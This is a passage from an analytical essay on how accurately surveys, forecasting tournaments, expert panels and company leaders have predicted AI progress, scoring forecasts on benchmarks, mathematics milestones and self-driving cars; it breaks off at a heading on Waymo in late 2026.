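Analysts derive the headline dates from respondents' answers, which never include the dates themselves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts first turn each person's answers into a continuous probability curve and then combine the curves, steps that both require judgment.

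Each respondent supplies only three points, such as a 10% chance in 10 years, 50% in 30 and 90% in 80. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to these points by adjusting two numbers, one for the curve's shape and one for its scale. The fitted curve gives the probability that the milestone has happened within any given number of years. Every gamma curve starts at 0% and approaches 100%, so the method can't represent someone who thinks there is a real chance that the milestone will never happen, and it converts that doubt into a very late date.

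The analysts then take the average of all the curves at each year:

average F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n

The published 50% date is the year when this average reaches 0.5. It can differ greatly from the average of the respondents' own 50% dates.

Suppose two researchers each think that a milestone, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving every year. One gives it a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years, and the other gives it a 50% chance within 100 years. The first researcher's probability for arrival within 26 years is then about 84%, and the second's is about 16%. These average to 50%, so the combined 50% date is 26 years away, whereas the average of their two dates is 55 years away. Averaging the probabilities gives more influence to the researcher with the earlier date here, because the other researcher still assigns some probability to the next few decades.

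The far end of the curve is less reliable. A respondent might give a milestone a 6% chance within 10 years, 11% within 20 and 25% within 50. A gamma curve that fits these answers reaches 50% after about 120 years. But the respondent gave no probabilities beyond year 50, and a differently shaped curve through the same three points could reach 50% in year 60. The FAOL date of 2116 was 93 years away when AI Impacts asked the question. For the half of respondents who gave probabilities for set periods, a date that distant depends heavily on the analysts' choice of curve.

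Some of the choices have little effect on the forecast. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* originally gave the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060. The choice of how to summarize the answers matters more. Levermore gives the 2016 survey's forecast for human-level AI as 2056, which matches the median answer of 40 years from people who named a year, but the survey's combined forecast is 2061.

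A published range can also look more certain than it is. The 2023 survey had almost four times as many respondents as the 2022 survey, so it estimated the average view more precisely, but respondents still disagreed widely. Of those who answered a question comparing their views with the typical AI researcher's, 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" about when HLMI would exist. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so the forecast date can change if the mix of respondents changes, even if nobody changes their mind.

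For these reasons, a survey's median is best treated as the rough centre of a wide range of opinion. Correcting it by a few years makes little sense when wording the question differently could have moved it by ten or twenty.

### Scoring the 2016 milestones

The surveys also include many narrower forecasts, some of which can now be checked. In February 2023, Levermore checked 32 tasks from the 2016 survey, using the answers of respondents who had named years. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. Levermore could only see what laboratories had announced, so he allowed for that year by testing the researchers' predictions for the first five and a half years after the survey.

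He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had happened. To find out how many the researchers had expected, he estimated the probability they had given each task and added the probabilities up:

(4 × 5%) + (14 × 15%) + (6 × 30%) + (5 × 55%) + (2 × 80%) + (1 × 90%) = 9.35

The researchers had therefore expected AI to achieve about nine of the tasks, and it achieved ten. Some of the judgments were subjective, and Levermore's 90% range for the true number is 7 to 15. Any unannounced achievements would raise the number. Even if the true number were seven, the researchers would have overestimated progress by only about two tasks, a much smaller error than the founders of AI made in their forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s.

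Levermore then tested the heuristic directly by recalculating the researchers' Brier score (lower is better) as if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long. He also tried a smaller delay, and the same corrections in the opposite direction.

| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Every task takes 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| Every task takes 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
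| As the researchers gave them | 0.19 |
| Every task arrives 1.2 times sooner | 0.21 |
| Every task arrives 1.5 times sooner | 0.26 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the tasks | 0.31 |

The researchers' own forecasts did best. Levermore's summary gives the two scores for a factor of 1.5 the other way round, with 0.26 for the later dates and 0.27 for the earlier ones. It isn't clear which is right, but either way both sets of corrected forecasts did worse than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. A later version of the post raises the original forecasts' score to 0.21, which is still better than the score for either correction.

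Adding a delay to researchers' forecasts can make them less accurate. Suppose researchers gave AI a 50% chance of achieving a task within 5 years. Levermore's test would count this as a 50% forecast, with a squared error of 0.25 whether or not AI achieved the task. Multiplying the forecast time by 1.5 moves the 50% date to 7.5 years, outside the test period, so the task now counts as a 10% forecast. The error falls to 0.01 if AI didn't achieve the task and rises to 0.81 if it did. The delay therefore reduces the total error only if AI achieves fewer than 30% of the tasks that researchers gave a 50% chance.

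The test has a flaw that probably makes the delayed forecasts look too bad. Levermore mostly rounded each probability down to the nearest one the researchers had stated, rather than fitting a curve to their answers. If they gave a task a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, he put the chance at 5.5 years at 10%, although a smooth curve would give a higher figure. The rounded probabilities were therefore lower than the researchers' real forecasts. Delaying the forecasts lowers the probabilities further, while bringing them forward partly corrects the error. So the difference between 0.25 for a small delay and 0.21 for a small advance is not good evidence that the researchers were too pessimistic.

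The score of 0.19 is only slightly better than the roughly 0.21 that someone would have scored by giving every task a 31% chance, the share that actually happened. The researchers were therefore only a little better than this uniform forecast at telling which tasks would come first, and in the later version of the post they were no better. Levermore's shuffled forecasts did much worse, but he tried only one random arrangement. The researchers succeeded mainly in predicting about how many tasks would be achieved, which nobody could have looked up in 2016. According to the heuristic, experts get this total wrong.

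Levermore judged that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. Applying one multiplier to all AI forecasts would improve them in some areas and worsen them in others. Someone with good reasons to expect delay in robotics would do better to push back only the robotics dates.

Scott Alexander's article in Asterisk covers the same survey but compares each median date with the year of the achievement, which shows the size of each error. Levermore's method is less vulnerable to censoring because it can also score forecasts for tasks AI hasn't yet achieved, where a low probability was a good forecast. Both analyses cover short-range forecasts, and Levermore cautions that accuracy over five years may be weak evidence of accuracy over forty. He also says he wrote his post quickly and checked it less carefully than a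 research report.

Even with these limits, this is one of the few direct tests of the heuristic on AI researchers' forecasts. A large group of researchers made the forecasts before the outcomes were known, and a blanket delay of 20% or 50% would have made them less accurate.

### A famous open problem

Levermore's check ended in early 2023. The survey forecasts that have failed most dramatically since then concern mathematics, and they were far too late.

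Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median forecast in the December 2024 survey for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. This was slightly later than the 2023 survey's median of about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved before 2026.

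On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that they can sometimes "blow up", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, using a model OpenAI had not yet released, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026). Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts.

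The researchers had predicted that the milestone would take about 29 years from December 2024, but it took less than two, a delay ratio of about 0.06. For the 2023 survey, the ratio is about 0.11, or three years instead of 27. The milestone was feasible earlier under the survey's definition, which requires only that a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year of trying.

The 2023 survey referred to "problems" in the plural, so one proof might not have been enough to meet the mathematics milestone. But Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported in December that AI-assisted work had produced solutions to several of them. Todd adds that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The Navier–Stokes work used computing and electricity worth an estimated $10 million or more, at least ten times the prize.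 That would matter for HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper than people, but the mathematics milestone has no such condition.

Another mathematical forecast failed in the same way. The combined forecast in 2023 was that AI would take 22 years, until about 2045, to prove theorems worthy of today's top mathematics journals. A solution to a Millennium Prize problem easily meets that standard.

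The early solution could be partly luck. A forecaster who thought the famous problem was equally likely to be solved in any year, with a 50% date of 2054, would have given it about a 4% chance of being solved by September 2026. The 2023 survey had 39 tasks. If each had a 4% chance of arriving extremely early, we would expect one or two to do so by luck, and people would write about those afterwards. Censoring adds to this effect, since the dates in the mathematics forecasts haven't passed and we can't yet see which tasks will arrive late.

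Luck is nevertheless a poor explanation for this case. One unexpected proof might have been a fluke, but solving several Millennium Prize problems and hundreds of lesser ones shows a general ability that the researchers didn't expect for decades. These results are very strong evidence that the researchers underestimated AI in mathematics. They are much weaker evidence about tasks such as wiring a new house, which the 2023 respondents put 17 years away, because a proof about fluids doesn't bring AI closer to doing that kind of work.

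Few people outside the survey did better. Todd, who also forecasts for an expert panel called LEAP, had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new insights. The mathematics result fits Armstrong and Sotala's view that forecasts of insight can be badly wrong, but it came sooner than forecast, a possibility the heuristic ignores. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

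The researchers thought that AI would need until the middle of the century to solve a famous open problem, but it took three years. A reader in 2024 who distrusted their optimism and multiplied their 29 years by 1.5 would have expected the first solution in about 2069. The researchers also seem to have regarded this kind of work as unusually safe from automation. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 which occupations would be among the last that AI could fully automate, respondents named "Computer and Mathematical" jobs more often than any other category. They may still be right about the occupation, because a mathematician's job includes more than proving theorems.

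## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels, scored

Forecasting tournaments test whether AI takes longer than forecasters expect more cleanly than surveys do, because researchers who answer a survey lose nothing if they are wrong. Tournament organisers score forecasts, often pay for accuracy, and write down in advance how they will settle each question. Since 2021, AI has usually progressed on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected. The main exceptions are the heads of AI companies, whose short-range forecasts have tended to predict advances too early.

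### The 2021 contest and its sequel

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters on Hypermind predicted AI's scores a year ahead on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. MATH consists of problems from competitions for top high-school students, and computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on it. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects.

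According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the superforecasters expected the best score on MATH to reach about 13% by June 2022, up from about 7% when the benchmark came out. They thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. On MMLU they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, and the result was 68%. The gain was nearly twice what they expected on MMLU and about seven times what they expected on MATH.

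People closer to the research did no better. The paper that introduced MATH had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Steinhardt's forecast for MATH was lower than the superforecasters', although he believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues. He seems to have learned from the miss. In mid-2022 he forecast the scores for July 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, slightly above it.

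The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of its 172 questions. Their Forecasting Research Institute report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, found that both groups underestimated AI progress. Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the scores that AI later reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. Superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Experts also gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Before the XPT closed, Steinhardt's contest had already shown that forecasters could badly underestimate progress on MATH.

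The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram that year, while experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Assuming that everything takes longer than forecast would have improved the climate forecasts but made the AI forecasts worse.

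### Benchmarks, chips and papers

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a tournament on AI progress with cash prizes. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts of a quantity into one probability curve. Prieto checked where on each curve the true value fell. If forecasters have no bias, the true values should land evenly across the percentiles, with as many near the 10th as near the 90th. Across all 69 questions, the values were spread evenly, but the forecasters erred in opposite directions on different topics. AI did better on benchmarks than they expected, while computing power and the number of research papers grew less. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though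 chance could explain the difference.

The overestimates fit the heuristic, but they are poor evidence that AI itself took longer than predicted. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and do little AI training. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field.

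The forecasts weren't very accurate. About 70% beat a flat guess that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. On a logarithmic scale where the flat guess scores 0, the tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus. Prieto found no sign that forecasts made two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead.

Earlier Metaculus forecasts did not underestimate AI. Prieto found no bias in forecasts on 34 questions from a tournament in late 2019 and early 2020, and cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 questions, which found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress. Tournament forecasters have underestimated AI mainly in forecasts that came due after 2021, and mainly on benchmarks.

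### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Half of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, about 17 years before the date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their forecasts for 2025 therefore help test the claim that AI enthusiasts always expect too much.

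The forecasters did well. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, was 40%, and the best score at the end of the year was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, which tests open-ended machine-learning work and where a score of 1 matches human experts, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They underestimated the scores on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks (62% forecast, 82% reached), and on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% reached). They overestimated the score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software (88% forecast, 80.9% reached).

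Luck made the overall FrontierMath forecast more accurate. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards, so the errors partly cancelled out.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, which is close to the 80% expected. Only 58% contained the correct figure for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The organisers had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure. But revenue grew 4.8-fold, and Epoch AI calculates that a forecaster who had the right starting figure and expected revenue to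 triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion.

Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The largest current exercise is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 and plans to run monthly for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and first three rounds, or "waves".

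The organisers invited experts whom policymakers were likely to consult, such as highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. In the first three waves, 339 experts took part, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The organisers calculate the prizes with scoring rules like the Brier score, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

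Panels like this attract people with strong views. Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for these differences, the main results hardly changed.

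For most quantities, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentile forecasts. This lets the organisers separate how unsure each expert is from how much the experts disagree. Each accounts for about half of the total spread. Because the same people answer repeatedly, Sarma and colleagues think LEAP may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise, which is hard in surveys that draw new respondents each time.

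#### FrontierMath and competitive programming

In the summer of 2025, the median expert forecast that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Progress that the median expert thought would take about five and a half years took little more than one, so the delay ratio is at most about 0.2.

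The panel's forecast for mathematical research did little better. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published its agents' solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. A single event can't show that 60% was wrong, but if the experts thought the chance was about the same every year, they gave it only about a 6% chance in the first year. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter put the chance by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

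In LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, experts forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

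That result came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems that AI had already solved. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the jump, but the forecast was still far too low. Todd gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53%.

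#### The spring 2026 wave

LEAP's organisers asked about AGI directly in the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. They defined it as a commercial system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional at the 90th percentile, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Panelists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did.

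The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date for AGI of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist in each group thought 80% likely. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40% (0.8 × 0.5), so quoting 2050 as their median date makes them sound more confident than they were. Their overall chance reaches 50% when their conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The conditional chance is 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% in roughly 2057. Both calculations are approximate because a group's median answers to separate questions don't have to fit together exactly.

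The experts' date also looks late compared with the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Researchers in that survey forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for 2047, even though HLMI also requires machines to beat people at physical tasks.

Panelists in the eighth wave also forecast AI's "time horizon" on software tasks, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task an AI can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and covered more than four fifths of the rise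 that the median expert expected by the end of the year. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

In the same wave, the organisers repeated a question from the previous summer about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and barely changed for the public. If these forecasters had been learning that AI takes longer than they thought, their ratings should have fallen.

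Most of the forecasts in the next two waves depend on how fast AI advances, so they aren't timelines. In the tenth wave, for example, the median expert expected rich countries' economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% recently, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

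How a forecast is scored can depend on the exact terms of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert in the ninth wave gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

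#### The dispute over slow and rapid progress

LEAP's best-known early result was misreported. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a "rapid" scenario, and a 28% chance that it would most closely match a "slow" one. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer, among other things.

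The organisers had asked the panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best description of progress. The answers were therefore expected shares of the panel, not probabilities of the scenarios. The two can differ, just as an election forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks that 60% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really had been rapid, and 10% would choose it otherwise. If *p* is the expert's probability of rapid progress, the expected share is:

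0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

This equals 23% when *p* is 26%. If the expert instead expects shares of 50% and 20%, because panelists will keep disagreeing whatever happens, the same 23% answer implies that *p* is only 10%.

After critics raised this in November 2025, the institute corrected the report. It now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The organisers chose this kind of question so they could settle a vague matter by a vote, but no one can get a probability of rapid progress by 2030 from the answers.

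### Company leaders and other optimists

The heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates than LEAP's experts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

Todd compared many people's forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months to October 2026, and concluded that company leaders were nearly the only group to expect too much. Things they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months, a delay ratio between 1 and 3, so the heuristic works for these forecasts. Todd calls the leaders' error small, and a reader who allowed for it would have predicted progress well over the period.

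It is less clear how to apply this correction to a longer forecast. If leaders' dates slip in proportion to the length of the forecast, something they promise in three years could take up to nine. If their dates slip by a fixed amount of up to a year, it would take at most four. We can't tell from six-month forecasts which is right.

Other evidence on leaders comes from the website AI Forecast Ledger (2026), which lists prominent predictions. By September 2026 it listed five as settled, and four of those had failed. Three of the failed predictions came from company heads: Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI becoming smarter than any person by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. The site collects the "loudest" forecasts, so its results are better evidence about bold claims than about leaders' usual accuracy.

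*AI 2027* has a record similar to the leaders'. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which is a delay ratio of about 1.1 to 1.4. But the scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd also scored his own forecasts. He joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. His forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the end of 2026 was also far too low. His revenue forecast may prove too high, and he was right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

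Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but he didn't know whether this would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so an AI that has gone from 2% to 4% is more likely to later go from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%. Forecasters who add the same few points every year will guess too low until the score approaches its ceiling.

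### The results together

"Too slow" in the table means that forecasters expected less progress than happened, and "too fast" means that they expected more.

| Exercise | Forecast | Median | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | about 13% | 50% | Too slow |
| Steinhardt's contest, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57% | 68% | Too slow |
| XPT, 2022 | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% chance (experts), 2.3% (superforecasters) | Happened | Too slow |
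| XPT, 2022 | Carbon dioxide removed from air, 2024 | 0.60 Mt (experts), 0.32 Mt (superforecasters) | 0.01 Mt | Too fast |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | AI benchmarks | Various | Mostly higher | Too slow |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | Computing power, paper counts | Various | Mostly lower | Too fast |
| Metaculus, from 2019 | Economic indicators | Various | Slightly lower | No clear bias |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
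| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Revenue of three AI companies | $16bn | $30.4bn | Too slow |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
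| LEAP experts, 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 8 | Probably too slow |
| Company leaders, as scored by Todd | Events "in six months" | 6 months | 6 to 18 months | Too fast |

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Superforecasters have predicted AI progress less accurately than experts. Across the four AI outcomes in the XPT, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Todd also finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most. People who distrust AI researchers' dates often turn to superforecasters, who have no stake in the field, but on these questions they would have got worse forecasts.

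Over all 38 scored questions in the XPT, including those outside AI, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either group, and its average member scored at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

The experts' better record on AI may come from optimism about their field rather than greater knowledge of it. In the XPT, experts expected more technical progress than superforecasters did in AI, hydrogen and carbon removal. The experts were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. We would see this pattern if people who choose a field tend to be hopeful about it, as AI Impacts suspected of AI researchers. It is hard to separate optimism from knowledge with only two fields to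 compare.

In LEAP's first waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did. By spring 2026, they gave an earlier date for AGI than the experts. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and members of the public said 2037.

Company leaders' dates were too early, which fits the suspicion that early forecasts come from people with a commercial interest in AI. But superforecasters and the public, who have no such interest, gave later dates that were often wrong by more, though on different questions.

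### Short horizons and shared errors

Most of these forecasts covered three years or less, while LEAP's date for AGI is 24 years away. Skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range forecasting. In the XPT, accuracy on the scored questions was almost uncorrelated with what people believed about risks by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think HLMI is far off, because the benchmarks may be weak evidence about it.

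Organisers also choose questions they can settle. Benchmarks have clear answers and quick feedback, so they are easy to grade and easy for companies to train their models on. Real research, by contrast, involves huge bodies of code and many tasks at once. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who forecast AI's abilities well, by taking trend lines seriously, have a worse record on politics, economics and culture. AI's wider effects will increasingly depend on these areas.

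Censoring also affects some of the most striking misses, since LEAP's forecasts for 2030 can already prove too slow but can't yet prove too fast. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same bias because it checked ten predictions for the year with five months still to go. Steinhardt's contest and the AI Digest survey avoid this bias because forecasters predicted scores for a fixed date and the organisers waited until then to check them. The contest's forecasts were too slow on both benchmarks. The survey's forecasts were too slow on some benchmarks and too fast on one, and their typical error was much smaller than the contest's.

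Finally, the errors are not independent. If the four AI outcomes in the XPT had been unrelated, the experts' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. But better language models raised the scores on all the benchmarks and helped win the Olympiad medal, so anyone who didn't foresee that one development got four questions wrong. The forecasters also influenced each other. A reader of the Planned Obsolescence post noticed that XPT experts initially forecast much higher costs for training the largest AI models than superforecasters did, then lowered their forecasts after the two groups talked.

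The long run of forecasts since 2021 that underestimated AI progress is therefore closer to a few large errors than to dozens of small ones. If AI progress slowed sharply in 2027, forecasts on many benchmarks could overestimate progress in the same year.

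## Forecasts about putting AI to use

Tournament forecasters mostly predicted test scores, and since 2021 the scores have usually been higher than they expected. Forecasts of when an AI product would be on sale or on the road have often been too early. Driverless cars are the main case, because executives gave many dates in the 2010s and nearly all of them have passed.

### What executives promised

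At the signing of a California law on testing self-driving cars in 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said you could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience one, according to eTeknix's *Robot Cars Will Fill the Roads Within 5 Years Says Google Co-Founder*. In October 2015 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, forecast a car that people could buy in four years. Fortune (2015) reported that he hoped his 12-year-old son would never need a driver's license, which Californians can get at 16. That same month, Elon Musk said Tesla would have a fully autonomous car in about three years.

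Ford announced in August 2016 that it would make self-driving taxis by 2021 (Korosec, 2016). In its press release (reprinted in Electrek, 2016), Ford promised a "high-volume" vehicle at level 4 of the industry's scale, meaning that it would never need a human to take over as long as it stayed within a set area and suitable weather. BMW and Volvo were also aiming for 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*.

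Brooks keeps a list of 20 dates that executives had given by 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and he counts none of them as met.

In 2017, Brin's deadline, Waymo (the new name of Google's project) was already testing cars near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. It opened a taxi service there in December 2018, with safety drivers in some of the cars, and began offering rides without safety drivers to the general public in October 2020. At the start of 2021, the Phoenix area was still the only place where Waymo offered the public driverless rides. By the end of 2024, San Francisco had a service that felt like an ordinary taxi.

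The delay ratio therefore depends on what counts as success, so the table scores each forecast three ways. The last column gives lower bounds, because nobody yet sells a car that can drive itself everywhere.

| Forecast | Date given | Taxi near Phoenix (2020) | Taxi in San Francisco (2024) | Drives itself everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brin, 2012 | 2017 | 1.6 | 2.4 | at least 2.8 |
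| Urmson, 2015 | 2019 | 1.3 | 2.3 | at least 2.8 |
| Musk, 2015 | 2018 | 1.7 | 3.0 | at least 3.7 |
| Ford, BMW and Volvo, 2016 | 2021 | 0.8 | 1.6 | at least 2.0 |

The two taxi columns are generous because they count Waymo's success for every forecaster, although the carmakers had promised vehicles of their own. Even so, most of the dates were too early. Musk's error about a car that works everywhere is already close to Simon and Newell's error about chess.

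Promises about putting AI to use are also the ones that made headlines. Fortune noted in 2015 that most car executives thought a commercial autonomous car was a decade or more away. They have been right so far if they meant a car for private buyers. But a commercial autonomous taxi service arrived in five years, so if they meant that, they overestimated the wait by a factor of at least two.

Musk made many of the famous failed forecasts. In every year from 2018 to 2025 he forecast some form of full self-driving for the same year or the next, and in 2019 he expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis within about a year. These forecasts are closer to one repeated mistake than to eight independent pieces of evidence that AI takes longer than predicted. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in each car, and by November 2026 it was running autonomous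 taxis in eight cities in Texas and Florida.

### Waymo in late 2026

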